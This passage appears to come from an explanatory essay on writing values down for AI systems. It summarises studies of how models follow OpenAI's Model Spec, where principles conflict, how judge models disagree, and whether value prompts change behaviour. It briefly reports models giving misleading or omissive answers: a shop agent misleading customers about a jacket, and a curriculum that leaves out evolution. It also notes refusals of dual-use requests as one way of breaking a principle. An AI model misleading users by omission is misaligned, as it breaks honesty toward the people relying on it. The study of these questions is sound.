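Some of the failures came from the wording of OpenAI's document, which asked models to try to prevent imminent harm but also to give only generic advice and admit their lack of training. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR might prevent the harm. Another statement asked for refusals of about one sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. That was easy to check, and OpenAI's models followed it much better than the others did.

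In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts between principles by generating over 300,000 requests that each set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user wanted a paragraph for a board meeting promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing would halve costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus graded how strongly each answer favoured either value. In more than 70,000 cases, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

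Models from different companies have different instructions, so the five OpenAI models are the better test. Judges checked their answers against the Model Spec:

| Requests | At least one of five models flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI's models disagreed strongly | 82.1% | 5.1% |

(The judges flagged an answer if it broke the specification or if they couldn't tell.)

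Zhang and colleagues traced some of these cases to direct contradictions. Models are supposed to assume good intentions, but the specification also restricts dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or someone planning harm, both complying and refusing break a principle. In other cases the wording was vague. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another the market, and the judges found that neither was "objective". The link between disagreement and failures doesn't prove that the specification caused every failure, since difficult requests could produce both.

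The three judge models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the same specification and the same answers, but any two of them agreed only 68 to 77 per cent of the time. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 judged the answer acceptable because it contained nothing false, while Claude judged that leaving out established science was itself inaccurate. The shop's agent faced the same question about omission with the jacket, and the long specification didn't settle it either.

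### The case for writing values down

A written value still has advantages. Anyone can read it, whereas researchers had to run further experiments to learn what their steering directions contained. A developer can change it in minutes, and an auditor can compare an agent's conduct with a particular sentence. Ahmed and colleagues showed that such an audit is practical. Their audit also found the faulty sentence about imminent harm, which is specific wording to correct that a bare setting such as 0.8 doesn't have.

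Written values are easy to change, but the evidence that a model's conduct changes with them is mixed. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt, which should have been easy to follow. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and it consistently made the match worse in the Claude models. They cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which a prompt improved the match by about 23 per cent with three values but only about 4 per cent with six. A short list of priorities may therefore work better than a long one, though the values also differed between these tests.

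Giving reasons helped in the training experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, but adding reasons to a prompt may not have the same effect. The evidence for worked examples is weaker, because including them in the constitutions that Dhoot and colleagues used for training usually made results worse.

Describing conduct specifically is the best-supported approach to writing prompts, based on the foraging experiment and the tests that put the same problem into different stories. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that both values and specific preferences steered agents browsing the web. Specific preferences made the agents efficient but narrow, while broad values led them to explore more. Whatever stood out on the page also influenced their choices, despite the instructions.

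Written instructions can also fail because the person writing them leaves something out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared agents that used people's written instructions with agents that used their past choices. People with more decision-making biases were harder to predict from either source, especially from their instructions.

For the shop, a fuller declaration might read: "Never claim that a product does something it doesn't. If a product won't suit the customer's purpose, tell them, even if they haven't asked. This matters more than making a sale, because customers rely on our advice. For example, warn anyone who expects heavy rain that the jacket will leak." An agent that followed this couldn't give any of the misleading answers in the table, and the shop could check its conversations line by line. None of these experiments compared a paragraph like this with "honesty: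 0.8" alone in the same agent.
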